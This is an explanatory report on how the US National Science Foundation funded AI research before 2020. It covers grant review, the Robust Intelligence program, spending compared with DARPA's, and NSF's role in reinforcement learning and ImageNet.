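# The US National Science Foundation's funding of AI research before 2020

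## How NSF funded AI research: grants, divisions and programs

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is an independent US government agency that funds research and education in most fields of science and engineering. Congress created it in 1950 "to promote the progress of science" and to advance the nation's health, prosperity and welfare. NSF gives grants to universities, colleges and other organizations, and runs no laboratories of its own. It funded more than 2,000 of these organizations, according to *Information and Intelligent Systems*, a 2007 NSF call for research proposals. At that time it supplied about a quarter of all federal support for basic research at academic institutions.

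NSF has funded work on artificial intelligence (AI) since around 1960. From 1986, most of that work came under one directorate, Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE). Within CISE, the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems (IIS) later ran most of the AI programs, the broadest of which, from 2005, was Robust Intelligence (RI). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a military agency, spent more on AI than anyone else from the 1960s through the 1990s. Still, people claim that NSF was the main civilian funder of academic AI, that its grants laid the foundations of modern AI, and that its programs prepared the way for the National AI Initiative, which became law in January 2021. Testing those claims requires knowing how NSF decided what to fund and which of its offices made the decisions.

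### From solicitation to award

A grant usually starts with a solicitation, the public document in which NSF invites proposals and states the topics, award sizes and rules. NSF 07-577, posted on 24 July 2007, covered the main research areas of IIS. Suppose a computer vision researcher and a linguist at two universities wanted $800,000 over four years to build a system that describes video in words. At that budget, theirs would be a Medium project, with a proposal due on 23 October and a title beginning "RI-Medium". They would have 15 pages for the science and up to three more to explain who would do what. If either of them appeared on more than two proposals in the competition, NSF would return every proposal naming that person without review.

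The proposal then went to a program officer, a scientist, engineer or educator at NSF who managed grants in a particular field. The officer read it and picked outside experts, usually three to ten, to review it. Applicants could suggest reviewers or name people to avoid, but the officer could ignore both lists. NSF asked reviewers to apply two criteria. "Intellectual merit" covered the importance and originality of the idea, the quality of the plan and the qualifications of the team. "Broader impacts" covered teaching, wider participation in science, shared infrastructure and benefits to society. Some reviewers worked alone and others met as a panel, but each gave a rating, wrote a commentary and recommended that NSF support or decline the project.

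The program officer treated those recommendations as advice and made a recommendation to the division director. NSF aimed to reach this stage within six months of receiving the proposal. A grants officer in a separate division then reviewed the business aspects of the proposal. Only the grants officer could commit NSF's money, and under the solicitation, researchers who hired staff on the basis of informal encouragement did so at their own risk. Grant recipients had to submit a report every year. All applicants received the full text of their reviews without the reviewers' names.

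NSF calls this process merit review. Program officers have more power in it than the phrase "peer review" suggests, since they choose the reviewers, group the proposals and interpret the reviews. But they mostly have to choose among ideas that researchers have already submitted.

CISE turns down most of the proposals it receives. Jim Kurose, then the head of CISE, told Florida's state universities in a talk that the directorate received 8,723 proposals in fiscal 2017 and made 1,819 awards, a success rate of 21 percent, using 390 review panels (Kurose, 2018, *Research Directions*). If every proposal had gone to a panel, the average panel would have reviewed about 22, of which four or five would have been funded. These figures cover all of computing, including networks and algorithms, so the rate for AI alone may have been higher or lower. A decade earlier, NSF as a whole funded a slightly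 larger share, about 11,000 of the roughly 40,000 proposals it received each year.

The type of program also affected who set the research agenda. RI was a core program, meaning that it took proposals in its field every year on questions the researchers chose. *Information and Intelligent Systems (IIS)*, NSF's 2008 solicitation (NSF 08-575), described the agency's core programs as representing the "long-term research interests of the computing community". NSF also ran crosscutting programs, each on a set theme and managed jointly by several divisions or directorates, sometimes with other agencies. Kurose's list of programs that supported AI included crosscutting ones on big data, health, computational neuroscience and robotics. A vision researcher with an unusual idea could submit it to a core program as it stood, but to get crosscutting money had to show that it served a theme NSF had already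 chosen.

Researchers also had some say in the themes. According to Kurose, CISE set priorities with input from an advisory committee drawn from universities and industry, workshops where computer scientists drew up research agendas, and outside committees that visited every four years. Kurose also lists Congress and the White House as sources of input.

### How DARPA chose

DARPA worked very differently from NSF, at least in the decades when it built up American AI. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing, describes the agency's early years, when it was called ARPA. Its computing office did not use outside peer review. A program manager who knew the field looked for promising people and ideas, and combined several contracts into one larger plan. To start a project, the manager had to convince the office's director and the agency's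 director.

ARPA's computing office funded teams. Robert Taylor, one of its directors, could not remember ever funding a single individual's work, reasoning that individuals had plenty of other places to apply. Unlike NSF, ARPA did not have to spread its money across the country, and it concentrated on a few centers, such as MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Project MAC, its program at MIT on sharing one computer among many users, received $25 million between 1963 and 1970, and about $1 million of that program's funding went to MIT's AI laboratory. In 2007, NSF expected to divide $55 million among up to 155 IIS awards, or roughly $355,000 each, in dollars worth far less than those of the 1960s.

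The contrast between NSF and ARPA has limits. ARPA's managers were mostly academics on two-year tours, and the National Research Council stresses how lightly they supervised the people they funded. Ivan Sutherland, another director of the office, thought that good research came "from the researchers themselves". The two agencies also paid for parts of the same work. Project MAC began on a time-sharing system that MIT had designed under an NSF grant. NSF also made bigger awards later, and by 2008 its Expeditions in Computing program offered up to $10 million over five years.

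The National Research Council judged that NSF's peer review served individual projects well but was unlikely to support large team efforts. ARPA could create a laboratory and keep it stable long enough for students to finish their doctorates, but it did little to help them continue the same research at other universities. NSF was an obvious place for them to apply because it funded individuals at a wide range of institutions. Comparisons of the two agencies therefore tend to favor DARPA if they count famous laboratories and NSF if they count professors with grants.

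### The offices that handled AI

NSF began with divisions for chemistry, physics and biology, but none for computing. Most of its early computing money went to machines for scientists in other fields. By 1955 its mathematics program had made a few grants in the theory of computation, and in 1962 NSF set up its first computing program, Computers and Computing Science, within the Mathematical Sciences Division. An Office of Computing Activities followed in 1967. According to the National Research Council, $11.3 million of the office's $12.8 million budget that year went to institutional support. The office funded AI from its much smaller research budget, through programs on pattern recognition and automatic theorem proving.

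Sources disagree about when NSF started to fund AI, partly because NSF had no AI program at the time, so the answer depends on whether a grant in logic or pattern recognition counts. Some put the first grants in the late 1950s. The agency's web page on AI, now titled *Super Intelligence*, gives "the early 1960s", and NSF's *Building the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* gives only "the 1960s". The start of robotics funding is hard to date for the same reason. According to Robohub's *NSF's 40 year history supporting US robotics research*, the first American grant with "robot" in its title dates from 1972. Laurent Siklossy, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, received $39,300 to work on problem solving and theorem proving.

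NSF kept moving computing between organizational units for another decade. *Computing and the National Science Foundation, 1950–2016* (Freeman, Adrion and Aspray, 2019) dates the Computer Science Section to 1979–1984. In the first half of the 1980s, NSF funded AI through both its computer research unit, which became a separate division, and a division for information science. NSF then brought computing together in CISE, founded on 1 May 1986 (Douglas, 2021, *NSF CISE Celebrates Its 35th Anniversary*).

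Within CISE, the Division of Information, Robotics and Intelligent Systems (IRI) handled AI until IIS succeeded it in the late 1990s. Grant numbers in the acknowledgments of research papers changed from starting with "IRI" to starting with "IIS". By 2018 IIS was one of four units in CISE, along with divisions for computing and communication foundations and for computer and network systems, and an office for research infrastructure.

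IIS no longer exists. NSF decided in May 2025 to abolish all 37 of its divisions, Harvey (2025) reported in *NSF initiates more layoffs amid major agency shake-up*. CISE now has thematic sections instead, under a restructuring that NSF announced in December 2025, according to the University of Florida's *NSF Announces Reorganization* (2026). RI remains a program in NSF's current solicitation, *Computer and Information Science and Engineering*.

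### Robust Intelligence

Before 2005, an AI researcher applying to IIS had to pick one of several narrow programs. The closest match was *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science (AICS)*, whose archived NSF page lists two aims. One was to build computer systems that could perform a wide variety of intelligent tasks, through work on topics such as planning, automated reasoning and machine learning. The other was to model human intelligence on a computer, for example how people form concepts or reason by analogy. Vision, language and robotics each had its own program.

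Robust Intelligence (RI) dates from 1 February 2005, when NSF posted the solicitation *Information and Intelligent Systems* (NSF 05-551). The first RI proposals were due on 5 May. NSF merged four programs into the new area: Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science, Computer Vision, Human Language and Communication, and Robotics. The 2007 solicitation adds a fifth, Computational Neuroscience, and calls the AI program "Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Systems".

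NSF explained the merger to applicants in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, saying that larger groupings would let it fund projects that did not fit inside any one of the old programs, along with a few bigger projects with several lead researchers. A year later, the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* for the 2006 competition described the 2005 arrangement as an interim step in reorganizing IIS. The 2006 solicitation, *Information and Intelligent Systems* (NSF 06-572), kept RI and added two areas: Human-Centered Computing, and Information Integration and Informatics. These three areas remained the division's core for the rest of the period.

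NSF 07-577 has the fullest definition. It describes RI as the computational understanding and modeling of the human and animal capabilities that show intelligence and adaptability "in unstructured and uncertain environments". The goal was perception, communication and reasoning that are general and integrated, and that are not limited to a single problem or context. A system of this kind would cope with new situations and with gaps or conflicts in what it knew. It would size up its surroundings, make plans, carry lessons from one task to another and explain its conclusions. The listed topics, which NSF said were not exhaustive, included:

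- architectures that combine reasoning, movement, perception and language, or that mix logical, probabilistic and other methods
- computational models of human cognition, including common sense
- computer vision, from contours and shapes to people, scenes and activities
- robots for unstructured settings, and systems of many cooperating agents
- speech and text, including translation, summarization and dialogue
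- the ways in which neurons represent and process information

The old AI program had given machine learning as an example topic, but neither the 2005 nor the 2007 description of RI uses the term, although both refer to systems that learn. By September 2008, the program's web page, *Robust Intelligence (RI)*, named machine learning among the research traditions that RI covered. NSF's current program page gives it a heading of its own, next to AI. The earlier omission suggests that in the mid-2000s the people running the program were focused on integrated systems that combined sight, language and reasoning. It doesn't show that NSF stopped funding learning research for three years, because the lists of topics were so open.

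Under NSF's 2007 rules, a Robust Intelligence (RI) project could work on one aspect of intelligence, but it had to lead toward the program's general goals. That year NSF also set up a separate area, Integrative Intelligence, for projects that combined several capabilities, arguing that AI research had focused on narrow ones for decades. NSF dropped the requirement for RI projects in its 2008 solicitation. From then on, RI supported advances in any of its fields as well as work that combined them, which in practice made it NSF's general program for AI proposals.

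NSF used "robust" in a broader sense than is now usual in machine learning, where robustness usually means that a model keeps working when its inputs change or when someone tampers with them, and is a standard topic in AI safety. The 2008 page contrasts robust intelligence with systems that use limited reasoning strategies or handle problems in narrow contexts, and it characterizes the robust kind by flexibility, resourcefulness and the use of real-world data in real time. The meanings overlap a little, since a flexible system should also cope with surprises. But the topic lists from 2005 to 2008 have no entry on preventing AI systems from causing harm or on keeping them under human control. RI was a general AI program and did not exist to fund safety work, though safety-related projects could receive funding, and in 2015 NSF invited RI proposals on systems that monitor and repair themselves.

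The Robust Intelligence (RI) program had the same award sizes as the other areas of the Information and Intelligent Systems (IIS) division. NSF sorted proposals into classes by total budget so that reviewers would compare proposals of similar size.

| Solicitation | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF 06-572 (2006) | up to $450,000 | up to $900,000 | up to $1.8 million |
| NSF 07-577 (2007) | up to $450,000 | up to $900,000 | up to $3 million |
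| NSF 08-575 (2008) | up to $500,000 | up to $1.2 million | up to $3 million |

In 2007 a Small project could run for up to three years, a Medium one for four and a Large one for five. NSF returned any proposal for more than $3 million without review. The Small class was meant for a single investigator. NSF expected to make up to 100 Small awards across IIS that year, up to 50 Medium and no more than five Large, so RI contributed to AI mostly through projects the size of one professor and a few students.

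### Where Robust Intelligence ended

The two sister programs also funded much work that most people would call AI. Information Integration and Informatics covered how to store, search and combine data and turn it into knowledge. Human-Centered Computing covered people and the technology they use. That program had become Cyber-Human Systems by the time of Kurose's 2018 talk, and has since gone back to its old name. Actual proposals were harder to place than the division into intelligence, data and people suggests.

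Data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of data, belonged to Information Integration and Informatics, even though it uses many of the same methods as machine learning. Research on text could fit either that program or RI. In 2007, a project to extract structured facts from documents matched the topics listed by Information Integration and Informatics. A project to understand and summarize documents matched RI's topics, but Information Integration and Informatics also listed summarization.

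NSF repeatedly changed where proposals on human-robot interaction belonged. In 2005 it advised that autonomous robots would most likely fall under RI, and interfaces between robots and people under a different area, Collaborative Systems, but called this mapping "a guideline, not a strict rule". In 2006 human-robot interaction became a separate area that cut across the division. In 2007 NSF closed that area and told applicants to send such proposals to whichever core area fitted best. Robotics as a whole later left RI. In March 2020 NSF created the Foundational Research in Robotics program, run jointly by the engineering directorate and CISE (Wright, 2020, *NSF Dear Colleague Letter*), and RI now sends robotics proposals there.

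A proposal in learning theory, the mathematics of what a machine can learn and from how many examples, could suit either RI, the IIS program that covered machine learning, or the Algorithmic Foundations program, which was in a different division of CISE. Under the 2008 rules, researchers named the programs most relevant to their proposal, and program officers arranged for those programs to review it together. Some IIS panels also reviewed proposals from more than one area.

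The overlap between programs was a minor inconvenience for applicants, but it is a bigger problem for anyone trying to add up what NSF spent on AI. Multi-agent systems, a standard AI topic, appear in nearly the same words in the 2007 lists for both RI and Human-Centered Computing. Kurose's slides address this by spreading some 17 research topics across the three programs and marking some as "core" AI areas and others as "allied" ones. Counting only RI gives too low a total, while counting all of IIS includes databases and social computing.

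## How much NSF spent on AI, and its share of federal funding

NSF was probably the largest civilian funder of AI research in the early 1980s, and by the government's count it was the largest in fiscal 2019 and 2020. But whether it was the main civilian funder of academic AI depends on which funders, recipients and research are counted. If military agencies are included, NSF's share for the early 1980s falls to less than a fifth. Most of the tables don't show how much went to universities, because they list the agency that paid but not who received the money. The biggest problem is defining AI. Depending on what officials included, NSF's annual total in the late 2010s was anywhere from about $100 million to more than $450 million.

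### The early 1980s

In *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1985), which advised Congress, estimated that NSF spent $5 million to $6 million a year on AI, out of $27.2 million to $34.6 million for the five main federal sponsors. DARPA spent an estimated $15 million to $20 million, the National Institutes of Health $3.5 million to $4.2 million, and the Navy and Air Force research offices together $3.7 million to $4.4 million.

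NSF's share of that total was about 18 percent, and DARPA's was more than half. Of the civilian funding the office counted, NSF provided about 59 percent and NIH the rest. This is the best early evidence that NSF was the main civilian funder, but the count omits NASA, which also paid for some AI research, including early work on DENDRAL, a Stanford program that deduced the structure of molecules. NSF's true share of civilian funding was therefore probably a little lower.

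NSF's AI grants were small. In fiscal 1982 it made 67 awards worth $6.077 million, an average of about $91,000. In fiscal 1983 it made 80 awards worth $5.150 million, or about $64,000 each. These totals count the full value of each award in the year NSF made it. Sixteen of the 1982 awards covered more than one year, compared with five of the 1983 awards, so some of the 1982 money paid for research in 1983. The office concluded that actual funding had probably risen somewhat, despite the lower total. If every multi-year grant ran for exactly two years, the 1982 awards averaged about $73,000 per year of research and the 1983 awards about $61,000.

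The 1982 awards went to 41 institutions. MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, where DARPA had built its university AI centers, received 27 percent of NSF's AI money that year and 20 percent the next. The rest of NSF's top twelve included Rutgers, Maryland, Pennsylvania and Yale. NSF may well have been the main source of funding for AI professors at those universities, though the office did not break down DARPA's money by university. NSF's 1982 total also included $302,000 for a non-university recipient, SRI International, an independent research institute in California.

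### DARPA and the turn to applied research

Before DARPA opened its computing office in 1962, American AI consisted of a few small projects, several of them funded by the Air Force and Navy. According to the National Research Council, DARPA provided most of the country's support for AI from then through the 1990s. One DARPA speech recognition program, which began in 1971, cost $3 million a year for five years. NSF's entire AI budget a decade later was no more than twice that annual amount.

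In the mid-1980s the civilian agencies gained ground, but only in basic research. The council's figures, from a 1992 study by Goldstein, separate it from applied research:

| Federal AI funding, $ millions | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, defense | 32.1 | 46.6 | 58 | 59 | 51 |
| Basic, non-defense | 12 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 26.5 | 35 |
| Non-defense share of basic | 27% | 26% | 29% | 31% | 41% |
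| Applied, defense | 56.5 | 86 | 159.5 | 161.5 | 178 |
| Applied, non-defense | 5 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Non-defense share of applied | 8% | 9% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Civilian funding for basic AI research nearly tripled from 1984 to 1988. Most of the increase in the civilian share of basic research funding came in 1988, when DARPA cut its basic AI research by $8 million and the civilian agencies added $8.5 million. The military paid for more than 90 percent of applied AI research throughout the period. The civilian share of basic and applied funding combined was 16 percent in both 1984 and 1988.

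Goldstein's figures don't list NSF separately, but they set an upper limit on its spending. In 1988, all the civilian agencies together spent $35 million on basic AI research, and DARPA alone spent $36 million, so NSF was not the largest federal funder of even basic AI research that year. If NSF still provided 59 percent of the civilian money, it spent about $21 million.

Military money moved toward applied work partly because of the Vietnam War. In 1969, amid public concern about the military's influence over universities, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. DARPA's managers now had to justify AI projects by their immediate military value. According to the National Research Council, the amendment quickly reduced some of the military's support for basic research. DARPA's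 AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, but the agency wanted more interim reports and more tangible results from them.

The amendment was 15 years old by 1984, so it can't explain the later figures on its own. The Strategic Computing Program, which DARPA announced in 1983, had a more direct effect. DARPA planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. Its planned applications were an unmanned land vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy. Its 1984 budget was $50 million, at least eight times what NSF had been spending on AI each year.

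DARPA budgeted Strategic Computing as applied research. The program added $435 million to federal applied AI funding between 1984 and 1988, based on the difference between the council's totals with and without it. Without the program, the civilian share of all federal AI money would have been 30 percent in 1984 and 28 percent in 1988. That is much higher than 16 percent, but still a minority, and it still did not grow.

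The gain in the civilian share of basic research also depends on how DARPA labeled its spending. The council warns that budget categories for programs like Strategic Computing are "somewhat arbitrary and subject to political influence". If DARPA had labeled a tenth of its 1988 Strategic Computing money as basic research, the civilian share would have been 36 percent instead of 41.

NSF was probably not the main funder of AI at universities in the mid-1980s. About 60 percent of the money from DARPA's Strategic Computing program went to industry, leaving up to 40 percent for universities and others. In 1984 that would have been as much as $20 million, several times NSF's AI budget. Some of it paid for chips and computer design rather than AI, but DARPA was also still funding its older AI work at universities.

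DARPA reduced some of its basic research in the 1990s. Its information sciences budget, which included basic AI work, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. In 1995, one applied program, Intelligent Systems and Software, received roughly $60 million.

### The 83 percent figure

In *Testimony of James F Kurose* (2018), Kurose told a House subcommittee that NSF provided 83 percent of all federal support for fundamental computer science research at US colleges and universities, "including AI". This figure covers computer science as a whole, so it cannot be used as NSF's share of funding for academic AI research.

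Suppose federal agencies give universities $100 for basic computer science, including $83 from NSF, and $20 of the $100 goes to AI. If the other agencies spend all of their $17 on AI, NSF has provided only $3 of the $20, or 15 percent. If they spend none of it on AI, NSF has provided all $20. In this example, the 83 percent figure is consistent with NSF providing anywhere from 15 to 100 percent of the AI funding.

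The figure also leaves out applied research, which received most of DARPA's AI funding in the 1980s (about four-fifths in 1988). AI research that agencies reported under another field, such as medicine or engineering, would be missing as well.

Still, the 83 percent figure supports the narrower claim that by the mid-2010s NSF was by far the largest federal funder of basic computer science at universities, even counting the military. A computer science professor doing basic AI research was therefore likely to depend on NSF, unless the other agencies were concentrating their smaller budgets on AI.

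### Reconciling NSF's AI totals

In 2018 Kurose gave several figures for NSF's spending on AI. In March he testified that it was over $100 million a year. In July he gave the National Science Board, which oversees NSF, a breakdown by program in *Overview of NSF investments and administration activities in AI* (Kurose, 2018). He gave two more totals in an October talk in Florida. Researchers at Indiana University produced another figure by searching NSF's records for awards containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" (Börner, Scrivner and colleagues, 2020, *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things*).

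| Amount | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million a year | Kurose, March 2018 | AI research in core and crosscutting programs |
| $104 million | Kurose, July 2018 | "Core" AI in the three main IIS programs |
| $158.5 million | Kurose, July 2018 | Eight crosscutting programs, added together |
| $120 million | Kurose, October 2018 | "Overall CISE investment" in AI |
| $195 million | Kurose, October 2018 | Everything IIS spent in fiscal 2017 |
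| $494 million | Börner and colleagues | 1,075 awards active between 1998 and 2017 |

Most of these figures are consistent with each other. The $195 million is too high for AI because it covers all of IIS. The $104 million is what remained when Kurose counted only core AI. It leaves out the crosscutting programs, which would bring the July total to $262.5 million. Some of those programs, such as the one on smart communities, plainly paid for more than AI, and several directorates shared their cost.

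It is less clear what the $120 million covers. Kurose's October slide listed both core and crosscutting programs, but the total is only $16 million more than the core programs alone had received in the July breakdown. He did not explain the total on the slide, but he may have counted only CISE's part of the crosscutting programs, and only the AI projects within them.

The $494 million covers 20 years, or about $25 million a year. The total is so low because the search counted a grant for machine learning or computer vision only if its record also contained the phrase "artificial intelligence". The same search for "robotics" found 3,074 awards worth $1.375 billion, and only 146 awards appeared in both sets. Even together, the two sets come to at most about $93 million a year. The keyword count is useful for tracking the use of a phrase, but it is a poor measure of what NSF spent.

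### The first federal AI budget tables

The government had no standard way to add up its AI spending until 2019, when officials created one in response to the American AI Initiative, a strategy the president set by executive order that February. The first tables are in the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019). NITRD is the program that coordinates computing research across federal agencies. The president requested $973.5 million for non-defense AI research in fiscal 2020, including $487.6 million, or half, for NSF. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, gave NSF's request as $492 million.

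The council's core AI category covered work mainly about AI, such as general methods for computer vision, machine learning and algorithms for language. NSF requested $245.6 million for this category, about half of its AI total. The rest was for AI work within ten other categories, including $44 million in data management, $43.8 million in robotics and $38.9 million in networked physical systems.

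A year later, the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2021 Budget* (2020) gave actual spending for fiscal 2019 and the amounts enacted for fiscal 2020, before emergency pandemic money:

| Non-defense AI research, $ millions | Fiscal 2019, actual | Fiscal 2020, enacted |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | 458.1 (41%) | 509.7 (46%) |
| Department of Energy | 257.7 (23%) | 171.8 (15%) |
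| NIH | 187.0 (17%) | 193.9 (17%) |
| Other agencies | 211.8 (19%) | 242.9 (22%) |
| Total | 1,114.6 | 1,118.3 |

NSF was the largest civilian funder in both years but provided less than half of the money. Its share of the civilian money that reached universities was probably higher, since NSF runs no laboratories and the Department of Energy has large ones. The tables do not show who received the money, so this can't be checked.

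The jump from Kurose's $120 million in 2018 to $458.1 million in 2019 came mostly from a change in counting. The new total covered all of NSF, not only CISE, and included AI work within other subjects. NSF's spending in the core category rose only from $230.6 million in fiscal 2018 to $235 million in fiscal 2019. The council warned that its AI figures were not comparable with those in earlier reports.

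NSF's lead also depended on how other agencies categorized their projects. In the core category for fiscal 2018, NSF was barely ahead of NIH, which reported $222.9 million. NIH had put all of its AI research in that category. In the next edition, it spread the research across many categories, and its core figure for fiscal 2019 was $52 million, compared with an estimate of $236.7 million in the first edition.

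Robotics shows the same problem. In the fiscal 2020 request, NSF counted its entire robotics category as AI, while NIH counted none of the $241.9 million in its own. If NIH had followed NSF's practice, its AI total would have been $444.4 million, close to NSF's $487.6 million. That total would probably have been too high, because NIH later shrank its robotics category, from an estimated $280 million for fiscal 2019 to an actual $15.4 million. Because the figures could change this much, the first tables are good evidence that NSF was a very large civilian funder of AI, but weaker evidence of how far ahead it was.

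A wider definition gives much larger totals. OECD economists found that funding for AI-related research at NIH and NSF together grew from $100 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2019, according to *Fact of the Week* from ITIF, a technology policy think tank. The council's total for the two agencies in fiscal 2019 was about $645 million. Much medical research uses AI without being mainly about it, so a wide definition is likely to raise NIH's total more than NSF's.

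### What DARPA was spending by then

The council's tables show dashes for the AI spending of DARPA and the rest of the Defense Department because those figures were not public. Only partial substitutes are available. Federal Budget IQ (2019) reported that Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, said in a September 2019 speech that the department was investing nearly $1 billion in AI. If that sum is added to the civilian request for fiscal 2020, NSF's share of the total is about a quarter.

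This comparison understates NSF's place in research. Kratsios's total included the Joint AI Center, which was set up to speed the military's use of AI and had a budget of $242 million in fiscal 2020. For DARPA itself, VentureBeat (2020) reported a request of $459 million for AI research in fiscal 2021, "up from $50 million" the year before. The $50 million was more likely the size of the increase, since DARPA had spent $187 million on AI in 1988. If so, DARPA's AI budget for fiscal 2020 was about $409 million, less than NSF's $509.7 million.

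Later budgets do allow a comparison of the two agencies. The fiscal 2025 request included $494 million for core AI research at NSF, $314 million at DARPA and $309 million at NIH, according to Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*. The rest of the Defense Department had another $233 million, which put the military ahead of NSF. With AI work in other categories included, NIH was also ahead of NSF, at $1.12 billion.

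## What NSF grants contributed to modern AI

NSF says its AI grants since the 1960s have funded breakthroughs that "built the foundation for technologies Americans use every day", among them Siri, Face ID, image generators and ChatGPT. Kurose (2018), in *Game Changers Artificial Intelligence Part II*, told Congress that the AI innovations companies were leading were "predicated on" decades of federally funded research, "including NSF funding". He also quoted Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who called NSF the place "where all interesting research gets started".

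Kurose's broader claim would hold even if DARPA had paid for nearly everything. His main evidence was a diagram from a 2016 National Academies workshop report. It has one track for university research, most of it federally funded, and another for industry research, with arrows showing where ideas or people moved between them. The diagram is reasonably good support for the claim that universities and companies built the field together, but it doesn't separate NSF's money from DARPA's.

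Saying that NSF funded a breakthrough can mean that it paid for the work itself, that it supported the researcher at another time or for another project, or that the work would not have happened without it. Comparing a paper's acknowledgements with the grant's dates and topic usually shows whether NSF paid for the work. Support for the researcher is the easiest to prove, since a CV is enough, but it is also the least informative. Showing that the work depended on NSF is much harder because it requires evidence of what would have happened without the grant, such as what became of similar projects that NSF turned down. NSF often uses the phrase "NSF-funded researchers", which can describe all three cases.

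### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, without seeing examples of the right answer. Developers now use it to train chatbots and many other systems. Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and his first doctoral student, Richard Sutton, won the 2024 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for laying the foundations of reinforcement learning. NSF announced in *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* that its grants had "made possible" Barto's contributions.

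The Air Force funded Barto and Sutton's work on reinforcement learning before the NSF did. Their 1981 report covers research done under an Air Force contract from September 1977 to August 1980. The research aimed to find out whether components that each pursue a goal could be combined into machines that understand images, recognize speech or make decisions. In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, Barto traces the idea to A. H. Klopf, an Air Force scientist who thought that living things try to maximize something like pleasure rather than merely keep themselves in balance. The Air Force asked for annual reports and a final report, and otherwise left the group alone.

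Much of the work the award honored dates from these years or soon after. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Sutton's 1984 dissertation developed temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects each prediction using the ones that follow it. *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems*, Anderson's 1986 dissertation, combined reinforcement learning with neural networks and credited three Air Force contracts but no NSF grant. Barto recalls that NSF grants later helped pay Sutton and Anderson as students, so NSF may have contributed before 1986. The surviving funding statements still suggest that the Air Force was the main sponsor of the early results.

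NSF's *Reinforcement Learning* presents the pole-balancing program and temporal-difference learning as examples of NSF-supported research. Neither it nor NSF's award announcement mentions the Air Force.

NSF was certainly funding the work by about 1990. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) acknowledged an NSF grant and an Air Force grant to Barto. The paper, presented at a control engineering conference, fits Barto's account that the group was by then connecting reinforcement learning to older mathematical theories of control, partly to interest experts in those theories. Barto and Sutton then spent about five years writing the field's standard textbook, published in 1998. NSF probably paid for part of this second stage.

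The money came from an unexpected part of NSF, its engineering division. The 1991 grant has an electrical engineering prefix, and Barto also credits the division. NSF's award announcement lists six other programs but not that division. At least three of the six, including Robust Intelligence, began after the textbook was published, so they can't have paid for the foundations of reinforcement learning.

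It is less clear whether the field depended on NSF. The Air Force was still funding Barto in 1989, so losing the NSF grant might have shrunk the group without closing it. The ideas had also spread abroad. In *Turing Award 2025*, Chris Watkins describes devising Q-learning in Cambridge, England, in the late 1980s. Q-learning, which became one of the field's basic methods, built on the pole-balancing work and on temporal differences. Watkins showed Barto a draft in 1989.

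Kurose told Congress that NSF's investments in reinforcement learning "have led to today's deep learning systems", and that reinforcement learning was the key technology behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. In the first statement, he confused two methods. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, and its breakthrough in image recognition came from training on labeled examples, without the rewards used in reinforcement learning.

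The link to AlphaGo is sounder, though indirect. NSF helped fund the development of reinforcement learning, which DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, combined with deep learning and a great deal of computing power to build AlphaGo. NSF was neither the first nor the only funder of reinforcement learning. Some of the reinforcement learning in AlphaGo descends from the work of Barto and Sutton, whose first results came out of the Air Force project. Learning a board game through self-play is older still, and Barto cites the checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM.

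### ImageNet

ImageNet is a database of labeled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released in 2009 with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. It became the basis of an annual contest, which a neural network from the University of Toronto won in 2012 by more than ten percentage points. Many people date the current AI boom to that result.

NSF says that Li had the support of an NSF early-career award when the team launched ImageNet, but the dates don't fit well. According to Li's CV (2011), the $548,795 award began in July 2009. Li had started building ImageNet in early 2007 and presented it in June 2009. The award was for a different project, on classifying events and interpreting whole images. It ran until June 2013, so it may have helped Li's group during the first ImageNet contests, but it can't have paid for the original database.

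A better NSF connection appears in the 2009 paper's acknowledgements, which list an NSF grant to co-author Kai Li, a senior Princeton professor, along with money from Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo. Kai Li was an expert in computer systems, and the grant came from NSF's computer and network systems division. Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* describes him as championing the project when few others did. According to the acknowledgements, Fei-Fei Li's research money came from Microsoft and Google. These sources don't show how much each sponsor paid toward the database.

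Fei-Fei Li has said that ImageNet won none of the federal grants she applied for. One comment on the proposals was that it was shameful for Princeton to research the topic. Li's account doesn't name the agencies, so NSF may or may not have been among them. The team had calculated that undergraduates paid $10 an hour would need 90 years to collect the images. It instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where large numbers of people do small tasks for pennies.

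ImageNet comes close to a direct test of whether AI progress depended on NSF funding, because federal reviewers turned the project down and the team built it anyway. It is not a clean test, since an NSF grant was supporting Kai Li, who helped make the project work.

NSF could claim more credit for Fei-Fei Li's training, because it gave her a graduate fellowship from 1999 to 2002. But she also held a private fellowship for new Americans in those years, so she might have managed without NSF's.

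### Handwritten digits

According to NSF, researchers it funded made a breakthrough in the 1980s when their neural networks recognized handwritten numbers. NSF's fact sheet *Impacts from Investments* describes them as Bell Labs researchers and traces today's software for predicting protein structure to their work.

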